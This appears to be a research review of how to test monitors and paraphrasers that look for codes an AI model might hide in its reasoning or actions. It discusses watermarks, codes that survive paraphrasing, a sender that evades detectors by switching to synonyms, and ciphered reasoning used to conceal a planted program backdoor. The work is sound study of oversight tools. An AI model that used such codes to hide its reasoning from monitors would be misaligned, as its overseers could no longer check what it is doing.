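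Each action looks reasonable on its own, so a monitor that reads one log has little evidence of a watermark. Rewording the agent's final message doesn't change which tools it used. A program that compares behaviour over many runs has a better chance of detecting a planted watermark, at least if the watermark is crude. Huang and colleagues also tested a red-green version that simply favours some actions over others. On simulated household tasks, it lowered the success rate from 89.5% to 78.8%, while AgentMark left it at 89.3%. A detector could catch the red-green version just because the agent completed fewer tasks.

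An ordinary agent just names its next action, so the list of probabilities is itself an addition. The sham arm should therefore include the list and draw from it with ordinary random numbers. The tester can also run the decoder on unmarked logs and with wrong keys, as Huang and colleagues did. False alarms fell by about half for every extra bit they collected beyond the length of the message, to below 1% with eight extra bits. This check confirms that the tester's labels are reliable, but it doesn't test the monitor, which has no key.

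Watermarks planted in an agent's actions could make a rewriting defence look more effective than it is. The decoder needs the agent's observations to recompute the random numbers, and when Huang and colleagues reworded the observations without changing their meaning, the bits matched at only 17% of steps. A code that arose naturally in an agent's actions might not depend on exact wording at all.

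The last kind of planted signal involves no text. A transformer keeps a cache of numbers for the tokens it has already processed, so that it doesn't have to recompute them, and agents built on the same model can pass each other this cache instead of a written message. *KVMARK* (Beheshti and Xu, 2026) marks the cache so that the pipeline's operator can check where it came from. At each position, a key selects 16 of the 128 numbers in each part of the cache, and the software adds a small amount to some and subtracts it from others. The key determines which numbers go up and which go down, so the shifts roughly cancel in any average that ignores it. Someone with the key can correct for the signs before averaging, so that the shifts add up.

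Beheshti and Xu found the mark in all 1,500 handoffs between four agents solving mathematics problems, with no loss of accuracy. The agents hand over caches instead of text, so text monitors and paraphrasers don't apply, and only a tool that reads the cache could find the mark. The closest equivalent to paraphrasing a cache is adding noise to it. Noise that cut the agents' accuracy from 92.4% to 1.0% still left the mark above the detection threshold, so a defence that scrambles caches could ruin the agents' work before it removed the mark.

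Without the key, the mark is hard to find. Beheshti and Xu used nine statistics to guess which 16 numbers carried it, and on average none got more than three right, compared with two by chance. The two classifiers they trained to tell marked caches from clean ones were right at most 37% and 23% of the time, where chance is 50%. They conclude that a learned detector can't find the mark, but a classifier that is right 23% of the time would be right 77% of the time with its answers reversed. The scores probably fell below chance because the clean and marked versions of the same cache were split between the training and test data, so the most similar training example had the opposite label. Keeping all versions of a prompt in the same set would avoid this.

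### Blinding, thresholds and sample sizes

One person should prepare the traces and keep the keys and labels, and another should run the detector on a shuffled set. Anyone who writes the monitor's prompt, excludes faulty traces or judges doubtful alarms should also work without the labels until the scores are final. When the monitor is a language model, the tester should remove file names, system prompts and anything else that reveals which arm of the trial a trace belongs to.

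A tester should set the detector's threshold on one set of clean traces and measure its false-alarm rate on another. If the tester uses the same 300 traces for both and puts the threshold just above their highest score, there will be no false alarms, however bad the detector is. The second set also shows how far the threshold is from its target, since it is only a rough estimate. With 1,000 clean traces, a tester who wants a 1% false-alarm rate might use the tenth-highest score, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.7%.

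A threshold that works on one set of texts can also fail on another. When Beheshti and Xu checked their 1,500 caches with wrong keys, no score exceeded 0.0070, so a threshold of 0.01 looked safe. On shorter caches, wrong-key scores reached 0.0120, and 0.4% of the checks gave a false alarm. Clean reasoning traces should therefore match the test traces in length as well as topic.

The number of clean traces needed depends on how low a false-alarm rate the tester wants to establish. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no alarms in n independent traces is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 300, this falls to 5% when p is about 0.01. So if 300 clean traces raise no alarms, the tester can be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below about 1%. In general, when there are no alarms, this upper bound is about 3/n. A single alarm in 300 traces would raise it to about 1.6%.

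This calculation assumes independent traces. If the 300 traces come from only 30 prompts, and results for the same prompt have a correlation of 0.2, they carry about as much information as 107 independent traces, and the bound is closer to 3%. The 1,500 handoffs in KVMARK are not independent either, because they come from 500 problems and each later cache contains the earlier ones. Counting problems instead of handoffs raises the bound from 0.2% to 0.6%.

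The hit rate needs a margin of error too. If a detector flags 90 of 100 plants, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 83% to 94%. A tester who splits the 100 plants among four strengths and four kinds would have only about six for each combination, far too few to estimate its hit rate well.

When codes are rare, even a well-measured detector produces mostly false alarms. If one trace in 1,000 contains a code, a detector with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-alarm rate would raise 90 real alarms and 999 false ones over 100,000 traces, so only about 8% of its alarms would be real. The table gives the share of real alarms for other cases, and the number of clean traces that must pass without an alarm to support each false-alarm rate.

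| False-alarm rate | Clean traces needed, with no alarms | Real alarms if 1 in 100 traces has a code | If 1 in 1,000 | If 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 48% | 8% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 90% | 47% | 8% |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 99% | 90% | 47% |

The table uses a sensitivity of 90%, which would be measured on plants. If the detector catches only 30% of emergent codes, the 8% becomes 3%. Testing more plants or clean traces would not reveal this gap in sensitivity, because it depends on how closely the plants resemble emergent codes.

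### Planted and natural cases in other fields

Software engineers have a similar problem. They want tests that catch bugs but don't know which bugs a program contains, so they plant small artificial ones called mutants, such as a minus sign in place of a plus. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, compared mutants with 357 real bugs from five Java programs. For each bug, they took a set of tests that missed it and the same set with one test added or improved so that it caught the bug. If mutants are a fair substitute for real bugs, the better set should also catch more mutants.

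Of the 357 bugs, 262 (73%) had a counterpart among the mutants, which are copies of correct code with a small change. Another 32 probably would have had one if the mutants had included stronger or new types. The other 63 had none, most often because the programmer had used the wrong algorithm, which a small change to correct code can't imitate. Token watermarks may have the same limitation, since they consist of many small local choices, while a naturally occurring hidden encoding might involve the whole plan of an argument.

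Mutants and bugs agreed partly because of a confounding factor: tests that run more of the program tend to catch more of both. The set caught more mutants in 94% of comparisons when the added test reached new code, but in only 59% when it didn't. Trace length could be a similar confounder in a trial of hidden encoding. Detectors may do better on longer traces with both planted and natural codes, even if the two have little else in common.

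*Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (Luo, Moran and colleagues, 2018) used the same 357 bugs to evaluate eight methods for deciding which tests to run first. Results on mutants overstated the methods' performance by about 20% on average. After the researchers removed trivial and redundant mutants, results on the rest understated it by about 3%. But the methods' ranking on mutants didn't reliably match their ranking on real bugs. A trial full of obvious plants would probably overstate every detector's performance, and even a well-balanced trial might identify the wrong detector as the best.

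In *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?*, Gay and Salahirad used a stricter standard. They counted a mutant as strongly coupled only if it made exactly the same tests fail as the real bug, for the same reasons. Only 9.9% of the mutants met this standard, even though all 32,002 were in lines of code that the bug fixes had changed. Yet 51% of the bugs had at least one strongly coupled mutant. So most individual plants are poor copies of real signals, but a varied collection has a decent chance of including a good one.

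Planted signals can also be too hard to detect. Andrews (2005) found that automatically generated software bugs resembled real ones, whereas bugs that people planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. A tester who devises ingenious codes by hand might therefore underestimate a detector.

In image steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in pictures, detectors become less accurate when the test data differ from the training data. *Deep Learning in steganography and steganalysis from 2015 to 2018* (2019) describes two kinds of mismatch. In cover-source mismatch, the pictures come from a different camera or were processed differently. In stego mismatch, the hiding method or the amount of hidden data is different. For reasoning traces, the cover source would be the model and the task, so a detector calibrated on one model's mathematics may need new clean traces before it is used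 on another model's code.

The accuracy a detector loses on material from an unfamiliar source varies a great deal. *Deep learning is a good steganalysis tool when embedding key is reused* (2015) reports that pictures from unfamiliar cameras seriously affected an older type of detector, while a neural network had an error rate of only 5.16%. But those pictures all used the same key, and the network may have learned its traces. *Multi-Contextual Design of Convolutional Neural Network for Steganalysis* (2021) found that training on ImageNet, a very varied collection of photographs, and testing on a standard research collection worked better than training on research collections and testing on ImageNet. The remedies in *Detection of Classifier Inconsistencies in Image Steganalysis* (2019) include training on a mixture of sources and choosing the detector whose training source is closest to the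 test images. A tester could apply both to reasoning traces.

Many airports project stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs onto scans of real baggage and record how often screeners spot them. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of these composite images. They judged 34% to contain a visible artefact or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for threats projected onto bags. The same planting method can be convincing in one kind of material and obvious in another, and a high hit rate may partly reflect skill at spotting fakes. A tester could check for this by asking readers who don't know which traces carry a planted watermark to pick out the ones that look doctored.

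## Experiments on paraphrasing

Researchers have tested paraphrasing on watermarks, whose presence a detector tries to confirm, and on hidden messages, which a recipient tries to read. Anthropic also uses paraphrasing to check whether its Claude models depend on hidden codes in their reasoning. Its published accounts of these checks don't mention planting a code to test them, so it is unclear what kinds of code the checks would miss.

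### How much of a watermark survives

Two early studies seem to disagree about whether paraphrasing removes watermarks. In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023), Krishna and colleagues trained a model called DIPPER to rewrite whole paragraphs. Its paraphrases evaded several detectors set to a 1% false-alarm rate, including one for watermarks. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, reported that the red-green watermark remained detectable even after people had thoroughly reworded the text, but detection required about 800 tokens on average at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000.

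The results are compatible, because a longer text can make up for a weaker signal. If the watermark was as strong as in Kirchenbauer and colleagues' earlier texts with δ = 2, the dilution formula implies that it survived at about a quarter of positions. A tester who used only 200-token texts could then report that rewriting had erased the watermark, even though another tester could still detect it in 2,000-token texts.

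### Messages that a recipient has to read

Roger and Greenblatt measured how much of a hidden message a recipient could still read after paraphrasing. In their set-up, an encoder answers a question while hiding a random string of bits in the answer. A paraphraser rewrites the answer, and a decoder tries to read the bits from the new version. GPT-4 judges the quality of the answers before and after paraphrasing, because training would weed out an encoding that made the answers worse, and nobody would use a paraphraser that did so.

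Roger and Greenblatt used 256 general instructions and 254 mathematics questions, for which the model wrote out its reasoning. Two of their six codes were adapted watermarks. In one, the message is the seed that splits the vocabulary into red and green tokens, and the decoder searches for the seed that gives the highest score. The other is similar but balances the probabilities of the token groups. Both need access to the model's logits, so they were run on an open model, Llama 2 7B. For the other four codes, Roger and Greenblatt instructed GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 to open with a particular stock phrase, give a particular age as its own, hide the message directly (which usually produced made-up acronyms or names), or devise its own scheme.

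The paraphraser was GPT-3.5, which should be too weak to recognise and preserve a code written by GPT-4. One prompt contained the answer and an instruction to preserve its meaning. Another also included the question, with an instruction to keep only what was relevant.

To estimate how many bits got through, Roger and Greenblatt counted how often the decoder recovered the whole message. If the message has n bits and the decoder recovers it a fraction f of the time, the capacity is

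C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f))

For example, a ten-bit message that arrives intact 20% of the time counts as about 1.3 bits.

Before paraphrasing, some codes carried several bits per answer with no noticeable loss of quality. Afterwards, almost all carried less than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. A typical Llama 2 answer to one of the general instructions had 783 bits of entropy, so in principle there was room for far more. The two watermark codes carried at most 1 bit. Only the acronyms and the self-devised schemes carried more, and they also lowered the quality of the answers the most. However, a version of the acronym code that avoided suspicious-looking answers still carried 2 bits on average, with only a small loss of quality.

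Paraphrasing did little harm to the mathematics answers, and the version given the question preserved almost all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5. On the general instructions, it lowered the scores of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's answers by 8%. At October 2023 prices, using GPT-3.5 to paraphrase GPT-4's answers would have added 5% to the cost and 50% to the waiting time.

Even two bits per answer can be enough. In Roger and Greenblatt's demonstration with election years, the model needed only one bit to indicate whether the user was liberal or conservative.

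The capacity formula can also underestimate the surviving information, because it treats a message with a single wrong bit as completely scrambled. In the ten-bit watermark from the discussion of longer messages, each bit is decided by a vote among its own tokens. After a rewrite that preserves a quarter of the positions, the whole message survives about 1% of the time, so the formula gives a capacity of 0.02 bits. But each bit is still correct 63% of the time, so the ten bits together carry about half a bit of information. Roger and Greenblatt acknowledge that their formula underestimates capacity, though two other estimates gave similar results for their codes.

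The result is a reliable upper bound on what models could hide only if models can't devise better codes than the six tested. Roger and Greenblatt point out that human-written programs have advantages over a model, such as hash functions and an agreed key. But a model with long training might find irregularities in language that people wouldn't think to use. They also expect paraphrasers to have trouble changing some choices. If a model illustrates an idea with an unusual example, a weaker paraphraser may be unable to rewrite the passage around a different one. It may also be unable to determine whether swapping two function calls in a program is safe.

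### The paraphrase-and-distil test

Roger and Greenblatt measured whether a message survives paraphrasing, but not whether a model relies on the message. Paraphrasing a model's reasoning while it is still working tests for reliance, but the interruptions alone can distract the model. In an exploratory test on an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic researcher asked the model to divide its thoughts into tagged blocks, and its accuracy on mathematics problems fell by 7% without any paraphrasing.

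Anthropic therefore uses an indirect test, which Anwar and colleagues call "paraphrase-and-distill". It starts from the base model, which is the model as it was before reinforcement learning, and works as follows:

1. Collect correct reasoning traces from the model after reinforcement learning, and have another model paraphrase them.
2. Fine-tune one copy of the base model on the original traces and another copy on the paraphrases. (Training one model on another's output is called distillation.)
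3. Compare the two copies on new problems. If the paraphraser removed a code that the model needed, the copy trained on paraphrases should do worse.

Anthropic first ran the test in 2025 on the early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 10,000 mathematics traces and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the paraphraser. The two copies performed almost equally well. Copies trained on empty traces, or on traces that only contained counting from 1 to 3,000, did poorly, so the reasoning was necessary.

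Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a similar result from 11,000 mathematics traces. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4 as the paraphraser, with a new prompt that made it reproduce large chunks less often, and tested both copies on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. For Claude Mythos Preview, it used 9,000 traces and an internal mathematics benchmark, and again found very similar performance. Later checks include one for Claude Opus 4.8, whose system card has a section on ruling out encoded reasoning.

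Anthropic concludes that whatever the paraphraser removed from the traces of Opus 4.6 did not contribute meaningfully to performance. The data support this, but the margin of error on the difference between the two copies could be as much as 6 percentage points, since AIME 2025 has 30 questions, with 16 answers to each.

Anthropic also concludes that most of the information Opus 4.6 uses in its mathematics traces is likely human-understandable. This is a larger inference, because it assumes that paraphrasing would have "largely erased" any hidden code. The best way to check that assumption is to plant a known code in the traces and repeat the test.

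### Planted codes that survive

Anwar and colleagues did the first part of such a check. They planted codes in texts and ran them through two paraphrasers, though they didn't go on to distil the paraphrases into new models. They divide codes in text into three types:

- Structural codes use the formatting, such as extra spaces, and don't affect the meaning.
- Syntactic codes use the choice of words or grammar, such as "big" or "large", and also leave the meaning unchanged.
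- Semantic codes use the meaning itself, such as which facts a text mentions.

Token watermarks are mainly syntactic.

Anwar and colleagues fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, for two tasks. In one, it summarised a loan application in a way that encoded the applicant's nationality. In the other, it saw only the summary and had to accept or reject the application. The correct decision depended entirely on nationality. A model that couldn't read the code could at best rely on the applicant's finances, which predicted the correct decision about 70% of the time.

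All six codes gave 100% accuracy before paraphrasing. Anwar and colleagues then had the original Qwen model paraphrase 1,000 summaries for each code, using two prompts. The milder prompt was adapted from the one in Anthropic's 2025 test. The stronger one was an instruction to disrupt formatting, word choice and sentence structure while preserving the content. The table gives the accuracy of the decisions after paraphrasing.

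| Type | What carries the code | Milder prompt | Stronger prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Upper- or lower-case headings | 100% | 61% |
| Structural | Numbered or dashed lists | 96% | 74% |
| Syntactic | "Employment" or "job" | 84% | 38% |
| Syntactic | Active or passive voice | 50% | 52% |
| Semantic | Meaning (first code) | 100% | 95% |
| Semantic | Meaning (second code) | 100% | 100% |

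The only code the milder prompt removed was the one in active and passive sentences. This is a poor result for such simple codes. The prompt Anthropic later used for Opus 4.6 may do better, since it leads to less copying.

The stronger prompt disrupted all the structural and syntactic codes, but accuracy for "employment" and "job" was 38%, below the 50% that random decisions would achieve if half the applications should be accepted. Reversing the model's decisions would make 62% of them correct, so some information about nationality must have survived in a reversed form. A fresh model trained on these paraphrases could learn the reversed code, so distillation might restore what the paraphraser seemed to have removed.

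Neither prompt disrupted the semantic codes much. Anwar and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable, because a paraphraser that preserves all of a text's meaning must also preserve any code in that meaning. Codes that don't depend on specific wording generally survive paraphrasing better.

The results show that paraphrasing can fail, but they don't show how often it would fail on codes that models develop by themselves. Anwar and colleagues note that such codes might be noisier than the ones they planted and easier to disrupt. A model also has more ways to hide something in the meaning of a loan summary than in mathematics, although even in mathematics it can choose which approach to try first.

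### False gaps and missing gaps

Anwar and colleagues consider paraphrase-and-distil a poor test because both possible results are ambiguous. If the two copies perform equally well, there may have been no code, or the code may have survived paraphrasing, so that both copies could learn it.

The copies might also perform equally well because neither learned the code, which could easily happen. In Roger and Greenblatt's demonstration, GPT-3.5 was trained on 2,000 examples of a code with only 18 stock sentences, yet it didn't learn to use the code accurately in two of the six training runs. A subtler code in 10,000 long traces might be harder to learn, even if the model that developed it depends on it.

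If the copy trained on paraphrases does worse, the paraphraser may have removed a code, or it may have damaged the ordinary reasoning. Anwar and colleagues used a model to compare 600 summaries with their paraphrases under each prompt. The model flagged damaged content in 16% of cases for the stronger prompt and about 3% for the milder one. One paraphrase changed annual expenses of $18,742 to monthly ones, and another changed 12 years to "a decade and a half".

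This damage affected decisions even when there was no code to remove. On 2,000 ordinary summaries, the stronger prompt reduced accuracy from 69% to 66%. Accuracy fell most for applications that should have been rejected, from 67% to 59%, because the paraphrases tended to omit or soften bad news such as high expenses.

Paraphrasing can also damage mathematics traces in a similar way. In one original trace from Anthropic's 2025 test, the model correctly arrived at −2 and then paused to double-check. The paraphrase replaced the pause with "This is wrong." Using a smaller base model, the researcher also deleted words at random instead of paraphrasing. Deleting 20% of the words hurt performance badly, by about as much for already paraphrased traces as for the originals. Damaged text may simply be harder for a model to learn from, and the same may be true of text in an unfamiliar style.

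Despite these problems, a null result is evidence against codes that the paraphraser would have removed and the base model could have learned. Planted codes would help establish which codes meet both conditions.

### Adding a watermark to the test

A tester could use a watermark to measure how thoroughly the paraphraser changes the wording, by generating the original traces with the watermark, paraphrasing them, and scoring both versions with the key. This takes little compute compared with fine-tuning two models, and it would replace some guesswork. In a discussion of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet result, the researcher guessed that paraphrasing had broken at least 20% of any link between wording and reasoning. On that assumption, encoded reasoning could account for at most five times the observed gap between the copies, or about 7 percentage points.

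If paraphrasing removed 75% of a planted watermark's signal, the multiplier would fall from 5 to about 1.3, and the bound would fall to about 2 points. But these figures would apply only to codes that paraphrasing removes at least as easily as the watermark. The calculation also assumes that performance falls in proportion to the amount of code removed, which may be wrong because performance might depend mostly on a small part of the reasoning.

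To check whether the test as a whole would detect a code, the tester has to plant one that the model needs in order to succeed. A watermark isn't enough, because the model can solve problems without it. The stock sentences for election years are a good candidate. Models trained to use them agreed with the user's politics 80% of the time, against 54% for models that answered directly. If a paraphraser scrambled those sentences, the two copies' rates of agreement should differ by about 26 percentage points. If they didn't, that would show that the test can miss a code that the original model relies on.

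With a watermark, the tester could also check whether the copies learn subtle patterns in wording. After fine-tuning, both copies would write new text, and the tester would score it with the watermark key. If text from the copy trained on the watermarked originals showed no trace of the watermark, that copy might well have missed a subtle code too, and equal performance between the copies would be weaker evidence that no such code existed.

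### What an erased watermark reveals

Anwar and colleagues' data allow a rough estimate of how well a watermark would have survived paraphrasing compared with their six codes. If a red-green watermark uses a hash that reads only the previous token, a position in the paraphrase keeps its signal when the same pair of neighbouring tokens also occurs in the original. Anwar and colleagues counted pairs of neighbouring words and found that 46% to 73% of those in the milder paraphrases also occurred in the originals, depending on the code, compared with 16% to 32% in the stronger ones.

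Before paraphrasing, a 200-token text at δ = 2 typically had a z-score of 8.4. This score would fall to between 3.9 and 6.2 under the milder prompt and between 1.4 and 2.7 under the stronger one, according to the dilution formula. The real scores would probably be lower, because many of the surviving pairs are common ones such as "of the", where the next token is highly predictable and the watermark is weak. With a threshold of 4, the watermark would often still be detectable after the milder prompt but usually not after the stronger one.

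Paraphrasing affects the planted codes differently from the watermark. Under the stronger prompt, the watermark would usually be undetectable in a single text, while the semantic codes still gave at least 95% accuracy. Under the milder prompt, the watermark would often be detectable, while the code in active and passive sentences was gone. So testing a paraphraser on a watermark may not show whether it removes other codes.

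If a paraphraser erases a watermark, that is evidence that it changes word choice enough to disrupt a code of about that strength in texts of about that length. The evidence doesn't extend to codes in formatting or meaning. To test those, a tester would have to plant separate codes and run the same paraphraser on clean texts to see how much ordinary content it damages.

A model whose outputs are paraphrased during training might learn to adapt to the paraphraser, which a watermark can't do. Schulz suggests training the model without a paraphraser and adding one only in deployment, or training with one paraphraser and then switching to a very different one. A tester who follows this advice should measure how well the watermark survives the paraphraser used in deployment.

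## Experiments on monitors that read text or compare behaviour

Paraphrasing can remove a code that nobody has detected, but a monitor has to detect it. Some monitors only read the text, some compare how well two models can use it, and others recompute how the sampling software chose each token. The same watermark can be nearly undetectable by reading, irrelevant to a comparison of behaviour, and very easy to detect by recomputing the sampling.

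### What a reader can notice

Unusual characters are the easiest signals to spot. *Security and Detectability Analysis of Unicode Text Watermarking Methods* (Hellmeier) tested ten methods of hiding the words "Secret Message" in Lorem ipsum filler text. Some methods add zero-width characters, and others replace letters or spaces with lookalikes. Hellmeier asked six language models whether each text contained a watermark. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly every time. Claude Sonnet 4 missed the watermark from one method, and Teuken 7B, a small model, detected the watermark from only one.

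This test mostly measures whether a model detects odd characters in its input, which a simple scanner can also do. It provides little evidence about false alarms because it included only one clean text. A model that wrongly flagged 90% of clean texts would still have had a 10% chance of classifying that one correctly. Reading the watermark was also much harder than noticing it. When Hellmeier told the models which method to look for, none returned the exact hidden words. When GPT-5 was also given the source code, it recovered the words for five of the ten methods.

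Dimgba and Williams planted three codes in the same 104 responses, which makes the codes easier to compare. One used invisible Unicode characters and another used synonyms. For the third, a key split the eight most likely tokens at each step into two groups, and the software had to choose from the group that matched the next bit of the message. This is like a red-green watermark that bans red tokens altogether, so the most likely token is excluded about half the time.

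Their detector combined a scanner for hidden characters with a classifier that used 17 measurements, 15 of them based on the probabilities two other language models assigned to the wording. The table shows its performance on topics absent from its training data. The last column uses a threshold at which the detector flagged one of the 104 clean responses.

| Code | AUROC | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
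| Unicode characters | 1.00 | 104 of 104 |
| Token groups | 0.99 | 51 of 104 |
| Synonyms | 0.73 | 1 of 104 |

The overall AUROC of 0.90 is the average of the three rows, so the same detector would have scored higher if Dimgba and Williams had planted more Unicode codes. The detector had also trained on labelled examples of all three codes, which no one would have for an emergent code.

A sender can exploit such uneven detection. In a follow-up with 48 responses, Dimgba and Williams simulated a sender that switched between token groups and synonyms whenever a message failed. By the last round, 19 bits were getting through, compared with 10 for a sender that never switched, and every successful message used synonyms. (The difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.)

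SynthID-Text doesn't leave even the clue that revealed the token groups, because on average it preserves the model's probabilities. A monitor that looks for odd wording should therefore give watermarked and unwatermarked text similar scores. If it flags 2% of each, it has done about as well as can be expected with one text and no key.

A red-green watermark leaves slightly more for a monitor to notice. In the earlier example with δ = 2, the monitor would have to notice about seven extra unlikely choices per hundred positions.

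### When the reader knows the rule

Even a model that knows the encoding rule may fail to read the message. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) asked three models to hide short messages under rules such as 8-bit binary, without specifying how the bits should appear in the text. In some responses, the models encoded the bits in word lengths, with an even number of letters for 0 and an odd number for 1. Eight words of 4, 3, 5, 3, 4, 4, 3 and 5 letters give 01110011, the standard computer code for the letter "s".

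Tailor and colleagues gave all three models the same 158 texts of this kind, along with the general rule. Gemini-3.5-Flash recovered 157 messages, GPT-5.4-mini 19 and Claude-Haiku-4.5 one. Gemini had written 153 of the texts, which may have helped. On a sample of 72 Gemini texts with various patterns, instructions on how to extract the hidden symbols raised Claude's score from 5 to 57 and GPT's from 16 to 30. A monitor may therefore have a low hit rate only because it wasn't given such instructions. A tester should try several models as readers, including the one that wrote the traces.

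Gemini's near-perfect score overstates its ability to read hidden messages. Tailor and colleagues edited 58 texts to change one character of the hidden message, for example from "me" to "ne". Gemini returned the original message in 44 cases and the new one in four. It had apparently been guessing familiar words from partial evidence. Trials that hide random strings instead of words prevent this kind of guessing.

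### The steganographic gap

A monitor doesn't need to understand a code to detect its effects. Anwar and colleagues compare two agents. The receiver may know the code, while the sentinel is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't. When the aim is to audit a model's reasoning, that model is the receiver, since it reads its own trace. Both agents attempt a task with known answers, once without the trace and once with it. The usable information I in the trace is the improvement in an agent's score:

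I = U(with trace) − U(without trace)

Here U is the best score the agent can achieve, such as its accuracy. The steganographic gap is the difference between the two agents' improvements:

Δ = I(receiver) − I(sentinel)

Dividing by the receiver's improvement gives the normalised gap:

Δ / I(receiver) = 1 − I(sentinel) / I(receiver)

Suppose a trace raises the receiver's accuracy from 50% to 90% and the sentinel's from 50% to 60%. The gap is 40 − 10 = 30 percentage points, and the normalised gap is 30/40 = 0.75. A normalised gap of 1 means only the receiver benefits, 0 means both benefit equally, and a negative value means the sentinel benefits more.

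In practice, researchers estimate U by prompting, which may not bring out the models' best performance. The measured gap will be too large if the sentinel underperforms, and too small if the receiver underperforms, perhaps deliberately.

### Planted codes that produce a gap

In their first experiment, Anwar and colleagues had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct write reasoning for three sets of questions. The receiver saw the original trace, and the sentinel saw a copy in which each word was encoded in ROT-13 with some probability. The table gives the normalised gap, calculated from their published accuracies.

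| Questions and sentinel | 0% of words ciphered | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips, 14B | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| School mathematics, 14B | −0.02 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Harder multiple choice, 14B | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| School mathematics, 3B | −0.32 | −0.09 | 0.42 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The gap rises smoothly as the cipher covers more words. In the last row, the sentinel is a smaller model that solved only 15% of the school problems without a trace and 93% with a readable one. It gained more from the trace than the receiver, which went from 32% to 91%. Using a weak sentinel could therefore hide a moderate amount of encoding.

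The design guarantees much of this result, because the receiver never has to decode anything. The experiment confirms that the measure responds to a known difference in access, but it doesn't show that a model can reason in ROT-13.

The gap also depends on the task. ROT-13 leaves digits unchanged, so Anwar and colleagues had to write the numbers out as words. When they kept the numbers as digits and ciphered every word, the gap on the school problems was under 1 percentage point, since the sentinel could still work out the answer from the numbers. When the task was instead to say whether such a trace mentioned being evaluated, the receiver was right 95% of the time and the sentinel 50%, a gap of 45 points.

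In the next experiment, the receiver had to use a code. Anwar and colleagues trained copies of a small Qwen model with reinforcement learning to track a coin through a series of flips. One copy reasoned in plain words. Another, the two-word copy, wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. A third, the four-word copy, could also write "East" for heads and "West" for tails.

| Receiver | Sentinel | Normalised gap |
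|---|---|---|
| Four-word copy | Plain copy | 0.92 |
| Two-word copy | Plain copy | 0.70 |
| Four-word copy | Two-word copy | 0.29 |

When the same copy played both parts, the gap was about zero. The gap was 0.70 for the plain copy, which lacked the codewords "Sun" and "Moon", and 0.29 for the two-word copy, which lacked "East" and "West". Both copies lacked two codewords, so the number of missing codewords alone wouldn't have predicted how much a sentinel could still decode.

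A third experiment used GPT-4.1, trained to write its reasoning in a cipher while inserting a hidden backdoor into a program. The task was to recover the secret input that triggered the backdoor. After 5,000 training examples, the receiver recovered it from 87% of traces, an ordinary GPT-4.1 from 80%, and GPT-5 from 30%. GPT-5, though newer, was a much worse monitor than GPT-4.1, perhaps because it had less in common with the receiver.

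After 6,000 examples, the receiver recovered only 24% of the secrets, and GPT-5 recovered none. With GPT-5 as sentinel, the normalised gap rose from 0.65 to 1, although the raw gap fell from 56 to 24 percentage points. The normalised gap measures the share of usable information that the sentinel misses, but not how much usable information there is.

### Public codes and false gaps

Some codes are readable by anyone. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications in a negative tone for English applicants and a positive tone for Welsh ones. Nationality again determined the decisions, so the tone revealed the right answer. But the base model, without this training, could use the tone just as well, and both models predicted 88% of the decisions correctly from the summaries. The normalised gap was −1 because the base model improved about twice as much as the trained one. A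 monitor that looked for slanted wording might flag these summaries, but the gap does not indicate a private code.

The gap can also be too large when the sentinel is less accurate on text in an unfamiliar style. Anwar and colleagues measured the gap for the six loan-summary codes from their paraphrasing experiment, using a sentinel trained on ordinary summaries. The gaps ranged from 27 to 52 points. The largest was for the code in upper- and lower-case headings, where the sentinel was right 48% of the time, compared with 68% on ordinary summaries. These coded summaries were also longer and more hedged. When the sentinel first rewrote them in its own style, its accuracy rose to 65%, so about 17 of the 52 points came from style. A sham arm with the same style and no code would expose this error.

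Anwar and colleagues also used the gap to train a paraphraser on traces from the four-word copy. They rewarded it for reducing the normalised gap and penalised it when the receiver's answer changed. The gap fell from 0.93 to 0.06. The sentinel's improvement rose from about 4 to 48 percentage points while the receiver's stayed at 51, so the paraphraser had made the code readable instead of deleting it. A paraphraser trained without the gap in its reward left the gap at 0.91. This approach avoids their main objection to ordinary paraphrasing, which is that it can't both preserve meaning and reliably remove codes. However, the training required a task with known answers and a receiver that already used the code.

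### Why an ordinary watermark leaves no gap

A watermark that only shows where a text came from should produce a gap near zero on ordinary tasks. Suppose a mathematics trace watermarked with SynthID-Text raises both agents' accuracy from 40% to 90%. Both improve by 50 points, so the gap is zero. The improvement comes entirely from the visible reasoning. The receiver doesn't have the key, which belongs to the sampling software. Even with the key, it would learn only that the trace is marked, which doesn't help solve the problem.

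Anwar and colleagues reach the same conclusion formally. If the hidden content is independent of the answer, given what the agents already know, decoding it can't improve their scores. They give a provenance watermark as an example that the gap can't detect. A gap of zero on watermarked traces is therefore the correct result, not a miss. If a gap does appear, it is probably because the watermark has made the wording harder for a weaker sentinel to follow.

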